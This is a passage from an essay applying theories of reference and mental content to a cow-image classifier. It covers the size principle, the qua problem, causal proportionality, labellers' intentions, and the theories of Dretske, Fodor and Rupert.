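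In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) traced most of the disagreement to the order of the trials. In the experiments that showed pictures one at a time, everyone had seen the larger sets before the single examples. Lewis and Frank ran 12 online experiments with 50 people in each, varying the order and the timing. When the single examples came first, people interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples than after one, by 1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations, whether the pictures appeared together or one at a time. When the sets of three came first, the effect disappeared for pictures shown together and tended to reverse for pictures shown one at a time.

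Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three Dalmatians treat the single one as a fourth. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain why the pattern was the same when the single Dalmatian had a different name from the other three, since a new name should have signalled a new category.

The narrowing effect looks solid, but its cause is less certain. *Learning Words in Space and Time*, by Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, presents a model in which the effect arises from interactions between neural representations of objects that are close together in space, time and appearance. This model fitted the 2011 data better than a Bayesian model that could switch the size principle off where that helped. But those data include the trials in the unusual order, which may account for part of what the two models were meant to explain. The test with six pictures has the same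 problem, so it isn't a clean test of whether extra examples keep narrowing a word's meaning.

### What the size principle takes for granted

A learner needs a list of candidate kinds before it can start the calculation. Xu and Tenenbaum got theirs by asking the adults in their experiment how similar pairs of the objects were. A clustering program turned the ratings into a tree of nested groups, and nearly every group became a candidate. The list left out odd sets such as "all dogs plus one particular horse". If every possible set of objects were an equally plausible candidate, the principle would always select the smallest set that contained the examples, which is the examples themselves. The learner would then conclude that "fep" covers only these three Holsteins.

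Even the tree contained a group made up roughly of dogs with a lot of white on them. This group is smaller than the group of all dogs, so the size principle gives it a slightly higher likelihood whenever the examples fall in both. The model still selected "dog" because its prior gave more weight to groups that are clearly separated from the groups around them.

The sizes also came from people's judgments. As a stand-in for the number of dogs or vegetables in the world, Xu and Tenenbaum used the average dissimilarity between the members of a group. The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' choices, and at 0.99 after the researchers multiplied the prior for basic-level kinds by ten. This is good evidence about how people generalise, given the similarities they see, but it doesn't explain why they see those similarities or show which candidates a neural network has.

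The principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the concept's members. In a district where nine cows in ten are Holsteins, three random cows will all be Holsteins 73 per cent of the time. Three Holsteins then favour "Holstein" over "cow" by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 1,000 in the table.

Wrong assumptions about how the examples were sampled do more harm as the number of examples grows, because the likelihood eventually overwhelms any prior. The learner then settles on the narrowest candidate that contains all the examples. Suppose that half of all cows are on grass and that "cow on grass" is one of the candidates. Twenty photographs of cows on grass favour it over "cow" by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. That preference would be reasonable if the photographs were a random sample of cows, but photographers may prefer to photograph cows in meadows.

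The most important assumption for the philosophical problem is that "fep" already has an extension for the farmer to pick examples from. The size principle can explain how a child learns how wide a class a word covers when other people already use it, but not how the first dubbing gave the word that extension, since there was then no extension to sample.

### Examples that come before their labels

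When a teacher picks examples from the concept itself, the process is called *strong sampling*. In *weak sampling*, the examples come from somewhere else and get their labels afterwards. Suppose a camera at a farm gate photographs every animal that passes, and the farmer then labels each picture "fep" or "not fep". If the word stands for *h*, the probability of getting picture *x* with label *y* is

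P(*x*, *y* | *h*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *h*).

The meaning of the word has no effect on which animals walk past, so P(*x*) is the same for every candidate. P(*y* | *x*, *h*) is 1 if *y* is the correct label under *h* and 0 otherwise. Three Holsteins labelled "fep" are therefore as probable if the word means Holstein as if it means cow or hoofed mammal, and the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 1. A learner with the priors in the table would still give "cow" 80 per cent after any number of such photographs. The absence of Jerseys among the feps would be informative only if some Jerseys had passed the camera and the farmer had labelled them "not fep".

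Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people are sensitive to this difference. In one condition, the experimenter chose all three examples. In the other, she chose one and asked the learner to find two more, and children who got both right earned a sticker. Learners made safe choices, picking objects that closely resembled the first, so both groups ended up with much the same examples. The group whose examples all came from the experimenter interpreted the word more narrowly than the group that chose two of its own.

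The original samples were small, with 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, ran five replications with adults, four of which were online. All five differences went in the predicted direction, though only two were statistically significant. Pooling them with the original results gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of the original estimate for adults.

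The usual training of a classifier works like weak sampling, however the developers obtained the pictures. They may well have searched for photographs of cows, which is closer to strong sampling. But the loss measures only how well the network predicts the label *given* the picture. It ignores how probable the picture was, and the size of a kind could make a difference only through that probability. Size can matter for a generative model, which learns to produce pictures of cows, because it has to divide a total probability of 1 among all the pictures it might produce. Including horses therefore leaves less probability for each Holstein.

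### Contrast classes

The loss does not favour small kinds, so the width of the class a classifier learns depends on its inductive bias and on its *contrast classes*, the things that have other labels in training. A negative example rules out every kind that contains it, under weak sampling as well as strong. For example, one Dalmatian labelled "fep" and one Labrador labelled "not fep" are enough to rule out "dog" and "animal".

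Suppose that all the pictures labelled "cow" show Holsteins. The nested kinds that remain open depend on what the other pictures show.

| Contrast class | Nested kinds still open |
|---|---|
| Cars | Holstein, cow, hoofed mammal, animal |
| Chickens | Holstein, cow, hoofed mammal |
| Bison | Holstein, cow |
| Jersey cows | Holstein |

A million cars rule out no more of these kinds than one car does, but a single bison rules out two. A contrast with bison still leaves some cases unsettled, because "hoofed mammal other than a bison" also fits the labels and includes horses. A network that told the two classes apart by the Holsteins' black-and-white patches might well label a zebra "cow".

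The same difficulty defeats one attempt to solve the qua problem. Sterelny's 1983 article required, among other things, that whoever introduces a word for a kind be able to recognise its members reliably. Jutronić reports Richard Miller's objection that someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials and tourist attractions. Similarly, a classifier that separates cows from cars perfectly in training may have learned to tell hoofed mammals from cars, or animals from cars, and its training record doesn't show which. Miller's remedy is to ask what the learner would have come to recognise if the sample had been a marsupial but not a kangaroo.

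### Fixed lists of labels

Many classifiers have to choose one label from a fixed list. The network computes a score *z* for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*).

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Suppose the labels are "cow", "car" and "boat", and a picture of a horse gets scores of 3, −1 and −2. The probability of "cow" is then 0.976. Scores of −3, −7 and −8 would give the same probability, because only the differences between scores matter.

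The output of 0.976 for "cow" when the network is shown a horse means only that "cow" scored much higher than "car" and "boat". The training data contained no horses, so the network never had to distinguish them from cows. As with the dog on the lawn, the answer is an error if the output stands for being a cow, but not if it stands for, say, being more like a cow than like a car or a boat.

A classifier may not put all examples of a kind missing from its training data under a single label. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) studied two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, and microscope images, neither of which is an ImageNet category. The classifiers scattered the pictures of each kind over many unrelated labels, and their internal activity varied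 much more from picture to picture than for cats, dogs or cars. Rangoli and microscope images are unlike most ImageNet images, so a kind that closely resembles a familiar one, as horses resemble cows, might end up mostly under one label.

Ponde and colleagues also looked for differences within a kind. Pictures of Turkish roads produced activity noticeably unlike the average for Indian roads, while pictures of standing cats produced nearly the same activity as pictures of sleeping ones. These networks may therefore separate "Indian road" from "road" more easily than "sleeping cat" from "cat", though the experiment did not test whether their labels reflect this difference.

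Developers can add a label for "none of these", but they have to train it on some set of pictures, which forms one more contrast class. If those pictures show only furniture and mountains, the labels still don't determine whether a horse counts as a cow.

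## Causal relevance and the labeller's intention

Some philosophers think that causation by itself settles which of a sample's kinds a word covers. They argue that a cause acts through only some of its properties, so a new word stands for the property through which the sample caused the dubbing. Others think that something in the speaker's mind has to select the kind. A classifier has no speaker, but people often label its examples, usually with something in mind.

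### Causes that act through one property

If somebody pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks from the heat, it breaks because the liquid was hot, not because it was acidic. Richard Miller used this example in 1992 to defend a purely causal solution to the qua problem. On his account, which Jutronić quotes, a speaker can use a sample to introduce a word for a kind if the sample, *as a member of that kind*, causes the speaker to acquire a reliable ability to recognise other members. Meeting a kangaroo, for example, would give someone the ability to recognise kangaroos, not marsupials in general.

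In *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, Deutsch (2021) goes further and calls the problem an illusion. He drops Miller's requirement that the speaker be able to recognise the kind. In his main example, as Papic describes it, a man called Adam sees a strange large creature in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The creature is also grey, loud and a mammal. Deutsch answers that its being an elephant caused Adam to speak, just as the liquid's heat broke the beaker. Adam wanted to name something, but Deutsch thinks he needed no particular intention or description to give the word a definite reference.

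Deutsch does not define causal relevance. The works he cites explain it by asking what would have happened otherwise, and Papic states the test for a cause *c* and an effect *e*:

- A property *F* of *c* is **causally relevant** to *e*'s being *G* if *e* would not have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.
- It is **causally irrelevant** if *e* would still have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.

The heat was relevant because the glass would not have broken if the liquid had been cold. The acidity was irrelevant, since a hot liquid that wasn't acidic would still have broken the glass. This test fails when two causes are each sufficient, as when two snipers hit the same target at once, but Papic sets such cases aside because they rarely arise in dubbings.

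### Too many relevant properties

Papic objects that the test can show that a property is relevant but not that it is the only relevant one. The beaker also broke because of the thickness of its glass, its shape and the pressure in the room. This is a problem for reference because a word must have a single referent, whereas a break can have several causes.

Many properties were also causally relevant to Adam's naming of the elephant. He would not have named it if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, if he had failed to perceive it, or if he had not intended to name anything. Yet "elephant" does not mean "large thing near Adam", and it certainly does not stand for an event in his eyes.

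A defender might try to separate *the* cause from background conditions. People say that a falling candle caused a house fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. Papic replies that this distinction depends on what interests the people discussing the fire, so it cannot provide an objective basis for reference.

She also questions whether the elephant's being an elephant was relevant. Adam might have decided that morning to name the next kind of animal he met "elephant", in which case he would have given a mouse that name just as readily. The role of the animal's kind in the dubbing therefore depends on what Adam intended.

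The examples of size and location are less damaging than they look, because a defender could require the referent to be a kind of thing, which would exclude places, sizes and events in Adam's nervous system. Papic would object that nothing in a purely causal theory justifies this restriction. But even with the restriction, the elephant is still a mammal and a vertebrate, and those kinds are harder to exclude.

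### The test applied to labelled photographs

Deutsch and Papic write about people who name things, but the same test works for the cow classifier. Ann, who marks the pictures that show a cow, gives the label 1 to a photograph of a Holstein on grass. In this test, that label is the effect and the thing photographed is the cause. The second column of the table gives a likely replacement for the cause.

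| Property of the thing photographed | What might have been there without it | Ann's label then | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holstein | Jersey cow on grass | 1 | no |
| Cow | Horse on grass | 0 | yes |
| Hoofed mammal | Dog on grass | 0 | yes |
| Animal | Tractor on grass | 0 | yes |
| On grass | Holstein in a barn | 1 | no |

"Holstein" fails the test because Ann would have accepted a cow of another breed. "Cow" passes, but so does every wider kind, such as "mammal", since anything that isn't a mammal isn't a cow. The test therefore rules out concepts that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, and positive examples have the same weakness.

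Miller's version has a further difficulty with nested kinds. As Jutronić quotes it, Miller's solution depends on two questions, one about a marsupial that is not a kangaroo and the other about a kangaroo that is not a marsupial, but the second animal could not exist. Jutronić's own objection is that the speaker faces a kangaroo and a marsupial at once, and that neither question explains which ability takes priority.

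The test does exclude "thing on grass", which the training labels could not do, by using labels that Ann would have written but never did. The results are reversed for Ben, who marks things on grass. He would have given a dog on the grass a 1 and a Holstein in a barn a 0. Ann's and Ben's labels are identical but have different causes, because they were trying to mark different things. The test therefore relies implicitly on their intentions.

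Which properties are causally relevant depends on the effect we choose. If the effect is the exact set of weights at the end of training, nearly every visible property of the cow and its surroundings is relevant, because a Jersey or a drier patch of grass would have changed some pixels and therefore slightly changed the weights. If the effect is the trained network's answer to a new picture, the test identifies the kind the network tracks. A network that tracks grass would change its answer if the grass disappeared. But if the network's output stands for whatever causes it, the network is not mistaken when it calls the dog on the lawn a "cow".

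Penelope Maddy faced the same difficulty in 1984, when she tried to determine what words refer to by looking at speakers' brains. She proposed that gold excites a different group of nerve cells than other yellow things or other metals do, and that a sample counts as gold because it excites that group. In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic points out that a distant cow may excite the cells that usually respond to horses, though the word "horse" shouldn't cover that cow. Maddy allowed for such mistakes by adding that the world is already divided into natural kinds, which the cells detect imperfectly.

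### Causes in proportion to their effects

The table suggests how to find the missing upper limit. A horse is a hoofed mammal, but Ann would have given it a 0, so being a hoofed mammal was not enough to get the label. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, holds that a cause should as far as possible be *proportional* to its effect, with nothing missing and nothing superfluous. His best-known illustration, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells, is a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets and no others. When she pecks at a scarlet target, it is better to say that its red colour caused the peck than that its scarlet colour did, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red.

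The definition uses the idea of *screening off*. One possible cause screens off another from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I* sets out Yablo's conditions as follows:

- A cause is **enough** for an effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
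- It is **required** if no more general version screens it off.
- It is **proportional** if it is both enough and required.

In Ann's case, "Holstein" is not required, since a cow of another breed would also have received a 1. "Hoofed mammal" is not enough, since a horse would have received a 0. "Cow" would be exactly right if Ann never made mistakes. But she judges from photographs, so she would also give a 1 to a convincing fibreglass cow and a 0 to a real cow completely hidden by fog. Her labels depend on whether the thing in the picture looks like a cow, so "cow-looking thing" is a more proportionate cause than "cow".

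A defender could object that Yablo compares a cause only with more general and more specific versions of itself. "Cow-looking thing" is not a more general version of "cow", because it leaves out the cow in the fog. Even if the objection is right, "cow" still isn't enough for the label. "Cow that looks like a cow" would be enough, but it is not required, because the more general "cow-looking thing" screens it off.

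It is also unclear whether generality should stop there. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the objection that Sophie might also peck if somebody tickled her chin or stimulated her brain electrically. The best-proportioned cause would then be a long list of alternatives that includes red targets. Likewise, Ann might give a 1 to any picture that her supervisor told her to mark. Yablo has suggested weighing proportionality against *naturalness*, which is how closely a property follows real divisions in the world. "Cow" might then be a better candidate than both "cow-looking thing" and the list, but this would be because it is more natural, and the causal theory would need a separate account of naturalness.

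Philosophers also disagree about whether proportionality is a condition on causation. If a bridge collapses because a bolt snaps suddenly, and a slow snap would have done the same, some hold that the suddenness did not cause the collapse. Others think it did, but that mentioning it makes the explanation worse or misleads the listener. On these weaker views, the animal's being a Holstein may still have caused Ann's label. We could then not choose between "Holstein" and "cow" on causal grounds alone, and would have to consider which makes the better explanation or the more helpful remark.

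### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen (2024), in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*, looks to the sample itself to settle which kind a word refers to. A cat has whiskers, hunts and looks cute, and its genetic material and ancestry explain why these features occur together. Reinikainen calls a property *super-explanatory* if it explains the vast majority of a kind's other properties, especially those that people readily perceive. The term comes from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau. The perceived features cause the speaker to say "cat", and being a cat explains the features, so the word refers to cats. Being a mammal also explains some of the features, but in Reinikainen's view not enough. To introduce the word "animal" in this way, a speaker would have to see a range of animals.

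This account gives a good reason to leave grass out of the concept of a cow, because being a cow explains an animal's horns, udder and hide, whereas standing on grass explains almost nothing about it. The account also lets the variety of the samples affect how broadly a word applies, as it did in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments.

Reinikainen's account is less convincing for closely related kinds. Reinikainen remarks that a tiger cub would share the cat's whiskers, hunting habits and cuteness. If so, being a feline seems to explain those features about as well as being a cat does. Narrower kinds are also a problem. Being a Holstein explains everything about an animal that being a cow explains, and it also explains the black-and-white patches. A learner who hears a word applied to a single Holstein should therefore take it to mean Holsteins, yet most people who hear a word applied to one Dalmatian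 extend it to other dogs. Reinikainen allows that a sample might have more than one super-explanatory property and leaves open what would then fix the reference.

### Descriptions in the dubber's mind

Jutronić explains that in Devitt and Sterelny's mixed theory, usually called the *hybrid theory*, whoever introduces a word must at some level think of the sample under a general term such as "animal" or "material object". Later speakers don't need the right general term. For example, people who thought whales were fish still referred to whales.

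The general term must rule something out. As Reinikainen observes, a speaker who says "let that thing be called a 'tiger'" has excluded nothing, because "thing" fits the whole animal, its stripes and its shape equally well. "Animal" excludes the stripes but does not settle how broad the kind is, since "Holstein", "cow" and "mammal" are all words for animals. A term that specifies a level, such as "that species of animal", would normally leave one candidate, and "that breed" would leave a narrower one.

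Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a more elaborate version in 2000. On their account, a speaker has in mind a description of the sample's observable properties and conjectures that some underlying property helps cause all of them. If the conjecture is correct, the word applies to everything that has that underlying property.

Hybrid theories can explain why some words fail to refer. Amie Thomasson imagines ornithologists who coin the name "Key sparrow" for what they take to be a new race of sparrows in the Florida Keys. The birds turn out to be robots planted by a birdwatcher. Thomasson thinks we would then say there are no Key sparrows, because the ornithologists meant to name a kind of bird. Reinikainen thinks they accidentally named a kind of robot, and that people might well keep the name for the robots. The case gives the hybrid theory little support for anyone who doesn't already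 share Thomasson's reaction.

The hybrid theory has two problems. The first is that it again has trouble with ignorance and error, as in the case of the demon cats. Miller mentions medieval scholars who were badly wrong about the nature of magnets but were surely talking about magnets. Papic notes that Devitt and Sterelny themselves doubted whether the first people to have a word for light had a true description of it in mind.

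The other problem is the familiar regress. If people named cats with the help of the phrase "animal species", that phrase must already have referred to something. Explaining its reference with a further description would raise the same question about that description, which Papic calls passing "the referential buck". Reinikainen adds that children learn "dog" before "animal", which is hard to explain if naming a kind of animal requires the wider concept.

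Martin Kusch developed this second difficulty into a dilemma. He argued that the causal theorist needs a description to answer the qua problem, but that a sceptic can reinterpret that description. Suppose somebody names a baby "Kripke" and intends the name to refer to an individual. The sceptic suggests that "individual" really meant "quindividual", a word for things that can consist of one person before 2006 and another person afterwards. Douglas (2018), in *The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism*, replies that other speakers would not accept such a use, and that the word's causal history determines what they accept. Jutronić objects that this explains how a community keeps a word's use steady after somebody has introduced it, but not what the word referred to when it was first used. Devitt himself has since wondered whether the qua problem is more a matter for psychology than for philosophy.

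### What labellers intend

The second drawback matters less to developers than to philosophers. A philosopher who wants to explain all reference in physical terms cannot take the content of anyone's intentions for granted, but a developer who only wants to know what a classifier's output stands for can start from the fact that Ann speaks English. If she intends to mark cows, her intention covers whatever the word "cow" covers, and the developer doesn't need to explain how the word came to cover those things.

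An intention can also settle cases that are missing from the photographs. Suppose that, under Ann's written guidelines, she should mark cows of any breed or age, but not statues or toys. She would still mistake a convincing fibreglass cow for a real one and write a 1, but that label would be wrong by her own standards. The hybrid theory can therefore select "cow" over "cow-looking thing", which proportionality could not do. Ann's intention also covers cases she may never have imagined, such as a cow on a beach. It fails to settle a case only when neither the guidelines nor the word "cow" settles it, as perhaps with the offspring of a cow and a bison.

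A large collection of examples may have no single intended kind, because many people contribute to it. Suppose Ann labels half of the photographs, marking cows, and Ben labels the other half, marking things on grass. If their supervisor has each of them relabel some of the other's pictures as a check, they will agree about every one, and nobody will notice that they intended different kinds. The supervisor's intention might decide which kind the collection is meant to pick out, but so might that of the company that ordered the labels, and the two could differ.

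Developers also collect pictures from the web together with their captions. Someone who captions a photograph "Sunday at the farm" is telling friends about a day out. If the caption includes the word "cow", the word has its usual extension, but the writer had no intention about what a future classifier's output should cover. Someone may even jokingly caption a picture of a garden statue "our new cow". Clicks carry still less information about intentions. A video service may train a system to predict clicks, but a viewer who clicks out of boredom has not labelled the video.

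When rewards are automatic, the relevant intentions are the programmers'. The counterfactual test gives a clear result in CoinRun, because getting a coin elsewhere in the level would also have earned the reward, and reaching an empty right-hand end would not. If the programmers wanted the agent to seek coins, their intention agrees with the cause of the reward, whatever the trained agents learned. In other games the programmers' intention may be less definite. Someone who puts a prize at the finishing line may want the agent to complete the level, and may never have asked whether that means getting the prize or crossing the line.

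### An intention outside the network

Even if Ann did intend to mark cows, we can still ask whether her intention makes the network's output stand for cows, as one version of Cappelen and Dever's AI Anchoring implies. A car's fuel gauge offers some support for the idea. The needle stands for the amount of fuel because engineers designed it to show that and drivers read it that way. If it sticks at "full" when the tank is empty, it is wrong, although it has no mind. The classifier's 1 is also a sign that some people made and others read.

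But the gauge gets its meaning from its users as well as its makers. Suppose a farmer buys Ann's network because it finds pasture well in aerial photographs. The farmer takes a 1 to mean grass and relies on it successfully. If users' intentions count, the same output stands for cows in Ann's office and for grass on the farm, with no change to the network.

The many intermediate numbers that the network computes between the pixels and the output are harder to account for in this way. Ann has no intentions about them and may not know they exist. Her intention can affect them only through her labels, which are the same as Ben's. If one of these numbers stands for hooves or a green texture, something other than Ann's intention has to explain why.

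A more general objection to letting outside intentions fix content is that what a state stands for should help to explain what the system does, and Ann's network and Ben's behave identically. Yablo considers a similar objection about people. A person on Earth who wants water and a counterpart on Twin Earth who wants XYZ reach for a glass in the same way, so the internal state they share might seem to cause the behaviour by itself. Yablo replies that this argument requires a true cause to screen off every competing candidate, which hardly any cause could do. If each comparison between two candidates were equally likely to go either way, six candidates would all eliminate one another about 99 per cent of the time.

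He also argues that facts about a person's surroundings can improve an explanation. A fielder catches a ball because she sees it, and seeing it means her experience will track the ball as it moves. An internal experience of a ball in a certain place would explain the catch less well.

This defence helps Ann only if her network tracks cows in the same way. If it recognises them in barns and on beaches, the fact that its output stands for cows helps to explain its answers. If it responds to grass instead, her intention explains none of its answers to new pictures, though it still gives the developers a standard by which answering "cow" for a dog on a lawn is an error. A standard that belongs to the network itself would have to come from the network's own history, such as a learning period in which its output came to depend on cows.

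## Learning periods, lawful dependence and functions

In the 1980s several philosophers tried to explain what thoughts are about in terms of causes, laws, probabilities and natural selection, without presupposing anyone's intentions or meanings. These theories suit trained networks well, because they do not require a network to intend anything and developers can inspect its causal history. For the cow classifier, each theory has to explain why an output of 1 stands for cows and not for things on grass, even though the two coincided in every training photograph.

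### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a mental symbol stands for whatever causes it. Suppose a pattern of activity in a woman's brain, DOG for short, usually occurs when she sees a dog. One night a distant fox causes it. We would like to say that she mistook the fox for a dog, but on this theory DOG stands for dogs *or* distant foxes, so she made no mistake. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984, and philosophers call it the **disjunction problem**, a disjunction being a statement with "or" in it.

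The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists other causes that a theory has to exclude. A dose of LSD might produce DOG, and so might a question about what kind of animal Fido is. Whenever the woman sees a dog, a pattern of light on her retina also helps to cause DOG, so the theory must explain why DOG is not about patterns of light. This last difficulty is called the *distality problem*. In the classifier, pixel values take the place of the retinal pattern.

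In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories, and 240 combinations of them, that try to determine a symbol's content from causal links and probabilities alone. In one theory, the content is whatever is certain to be present when the symbol occurs. In another, it is whatever makes the symbol more probable than any other candidate does. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both.

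Rival kinds make things harder still. Nothing is both a dog and a fox, whereas every cow in the training photographs was also a thing on grass. If we take the probabilities from the training distribution, then

P(cow | output 1) = P(on grass | output 1), and

P(output 1 | cow) = P(output 1 | on grass).

A theory that uses only these numbers must accept both kinds as the content or reject both.

### Dretske's learning period

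Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) says that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the state, the probability that it is so is 1. The state's content is the most specific information it carries, the piece that no other piece includes. Since a state cannot carry false information, this account leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore added a learning period, in which a teacher trains the learner until the symbol DOG occurs only when a dog is present. The symbol's content depends on the information it carried in that period, so if a fox triggers it later, it misrepresents the fox as a dog.

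Machine learning has a similar division between training and use. On Dretske's account, the output would get its content during training, and we could then count later answers as right or wrong.

Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning a symbol from having learned it. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time before their use becomes stable, and perhaps nobody ever stops learning. This is less of a problem for a classifier, which has a last training step, but the problem returns if the developers later train the network on new pictures. Even a sharp boundary can be arbitrary. Developers may stop training because they run out of money, which seems a poor reason for a concept to have one extension rather than another.

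Fodor's other objection is more damaging. Suppose the learner meets a fox just after the lessons end, and DOG occurs. The same fox would have triggered DOG just before the lessons ended, if it had appeared then. We could equally say that the learner acquired a symbol for dogs or foxes, and that no fox happened to appear during the lessons. Likewise, the network would have labelled a dog on a lawn "cow" just before its last training step.

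A defender can reply that the teacher would have corrected the learner. For the network, a label of 0 on the dog would have produced a large loss and changed the weights. But Ann would have labelled the dog 0 and Ben would have labelled it 1, so the reply depends on what the teacher meant to teach, which Dretske wanted to avoid relying on.

Even without these objections, the learning period does not establish that the output means "cow", because the output carried information about grass as reliably as about cows. Dretske's preference for the most specific information seems to favour "cow on grass", which would leave a cow on a beach outside the extension. He could insist that information requires a lawful connection and not just a coincidence among photographs. But if the network responds to grass, the lawful connection is with grass, and the connection with cows depends on where the cows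 were photographed.

### The bird and the butterflies

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more heavily on functions that a creature acquires by learning. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, explain the idea with a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain indicates the light, meaning that the two are lawfully correlated, but the state has no effect on the rat's paw. With training, the state comes to cause presses *because* it indicates the light. Dretske concludes that the state has acquired the function of indicating the light and therefore represents it.

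Lockery and Stich argue that functions of this sort are not specific enough. Their main case, taken from Dretske, is a bird that eats monarch butterflies. Most monarchs taste foul because they store a poison from the plants they feed on, and the bird soon learns to avoid them. It then also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. The bird's brain state indicates foul-tasting monarchs, monarchs in general, and monarchs or viceroys.

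One option is that the state represents whatever produced the learning, here only the foul-tasting monarchs. But if the rat got food only some of the times it pressed during a flash, its brain state would then represent only the rewarded flashes, even though the rat cannot tell them from the others and presses at all of them. The other option is that the state represents whatever triggers it. That includes viceroys, so the bird is never wrong. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animal behaviour but too coarse for human belief.

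The classifier raises the same difficulty. Suppose one of its units detects green texture, and training strengthens that unit's connection to the output because pictures with that texture were usually labeled 1. If the output represents whatever trained it, it represents only the training pictures labeled 1, but if it represents whatever activates it, it represents grass. "Cow" lies somewhere between these readings, as "monarch" does for the bird.

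### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed his own solution in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Foxes cause DOG only because dogs do, since it is by looking like dogs that foxes cause it. Dogs do not cause DOG because foxes do. A person who learned to recognise foxes would break the connection between foxes and DOG and leave the one between dogs and DOG intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory as three conditions, which together are enough for a symbol *S* to mean *X*:

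1. It is a law that *X*s cause *S*.
2. If anything else causes *S*, its doing so depends on the fact that *X*s cause *S*, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not merely a matter of history.

If a network relies on the background, as many image classifiers do to some extent, cows cause it to output 1 only by way of the grass they stand on. Cows in meadows would no longer cause that output if a drought turned all the grass brown, but meadows would still cause it if farmers moved all the cows into barns. The connection between cows and the output therefore depends on the connection between grass and the output, but not vice versa. On Fodor's conditions, the output means grass, although the developers wanted it to mean cow.

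They might object that the network would never have responded to grass if Ann had not set out to label cows. This dependence runs in the right direction, but the third condition excludes it because it lies in the past. Fodor had good reason for that condition. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell does so only because food made it salivate first, yet its salivation does not mean "food". Someone might also learn to apply DOG to dogs by looking only at foxes, and we would not want DOG to mean "fox" as a result.

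The theory also doesn't clearly give the right answer for a good network, one that recognises cows on beaches and in barns. Fodor considered a simplified case in which dogs cause DOG only by producing one particular visual pattern. If the pattern stopped causing DOG, dogs would stop causing it too, but if dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still cause DOG. So DOG would mean the pattern. Real dogs produce many different patterns, and there may be no single connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns no meaning. Similarly, the good network's output would either mean "cow-looking image" or be assigned no meaning.

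In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins doubts that the required asymmetry exists even in Fodor's favourite cases. Suppose shrews cause someone's MOUSE symbol because they look like mice. The connection between an animal and the symbol can break in two ways. Either mouse-like looks stop causing MOUSE, which breaks the connection for both mice and shrews, or one of the animals stops looking like a mouse, which breaks the connection only for that animal. Fodor gets his asymmetry only by breaking the mouse connection in the first way and the shrew connection in the second. Cummins has no decisive argument against doing this, but thinks a theory with such tricky conditions no longer explains why the symbol means "mouse".

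The grass example is less open to this objection because the drought and the move to the barns both change the scene without changing the network, and they still produce an asymmetry. The theory therefore gives a clearer result for "grass" than for "mouse".

### Rupert's best test

*The Best Test Theory of Extension* (Rupert 1999) replaces laws with a count of what has actually caused a thinker's mental symbols. A symbol stands for the natural kind with the highest *success rate* for that symbol. The success rate of horses for the symbol HORSE is the share of occasions on which horses caused HORSE, out of all the occasions on which they caused the thinker to use any mental symbol. If horses have caused the thinker to use a symbol 100 times, and the symbol was HORSE 45 times, the rate is 45 per cent.

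A kind can have a high success rate in causing a symbol even if it causes few of the symbol's occurrences. Rupert supposes that horses cause perhaps 5 per cent of his own HORSE thoughts, since most come from conversation or from other thoughts. But when a horse does make him think of anything, he thinks HORSE nearly every time. A cow on a dark night may occasionally cause HORSE, but cows usually cause other symbols, so their success rate is low. Rupert's theory uses this difference in success rates to deal with the disjunction problem.

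It applies only to symbols whose extension does not depend on the thinker's intentions. Rupert expects to find these mainly in infants, but a classifier's outputs would also qualify. The table gives invented counts for a network whose outputs depend mostly on the grass.

| What the picture contains | Pictures | Answers of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow and grass, in training | 500 | 490 |
| Cow without grass, after training | 100 | 10 |
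| Grass without a cow, after training | 100 | 90 |

At the end of training, cows and grass both have a success rate of 490/500, or 98 per cent. Rupert allows a symbol to cover two kinds if their rates are nearly equal and well above the rest, so the output covers both. After the later pictures, the rate is 500/600, or 83 per cent, for cows and 580/600, or 97 per cent, for grass. The output now seems to stand for grass. Its extension has changed because people showed the network different pictures, even though the network's weights stayed the same.

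These counts assume that the cow helped to cause every answer given in its presence. Rupert tests this by asking whether the symbol would still have occurred if the object had had no effect on the thinker. If a network responded only to grass, we could replace the cow in the picture with more meadow and get the same answer. By that test, cows caused none of the 490 answers, and grass comes out ahead of cows from the start. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds excludes an artificial class such as "things on grass", but grass is a family of plants, so the restriction does not obviously rule it out.

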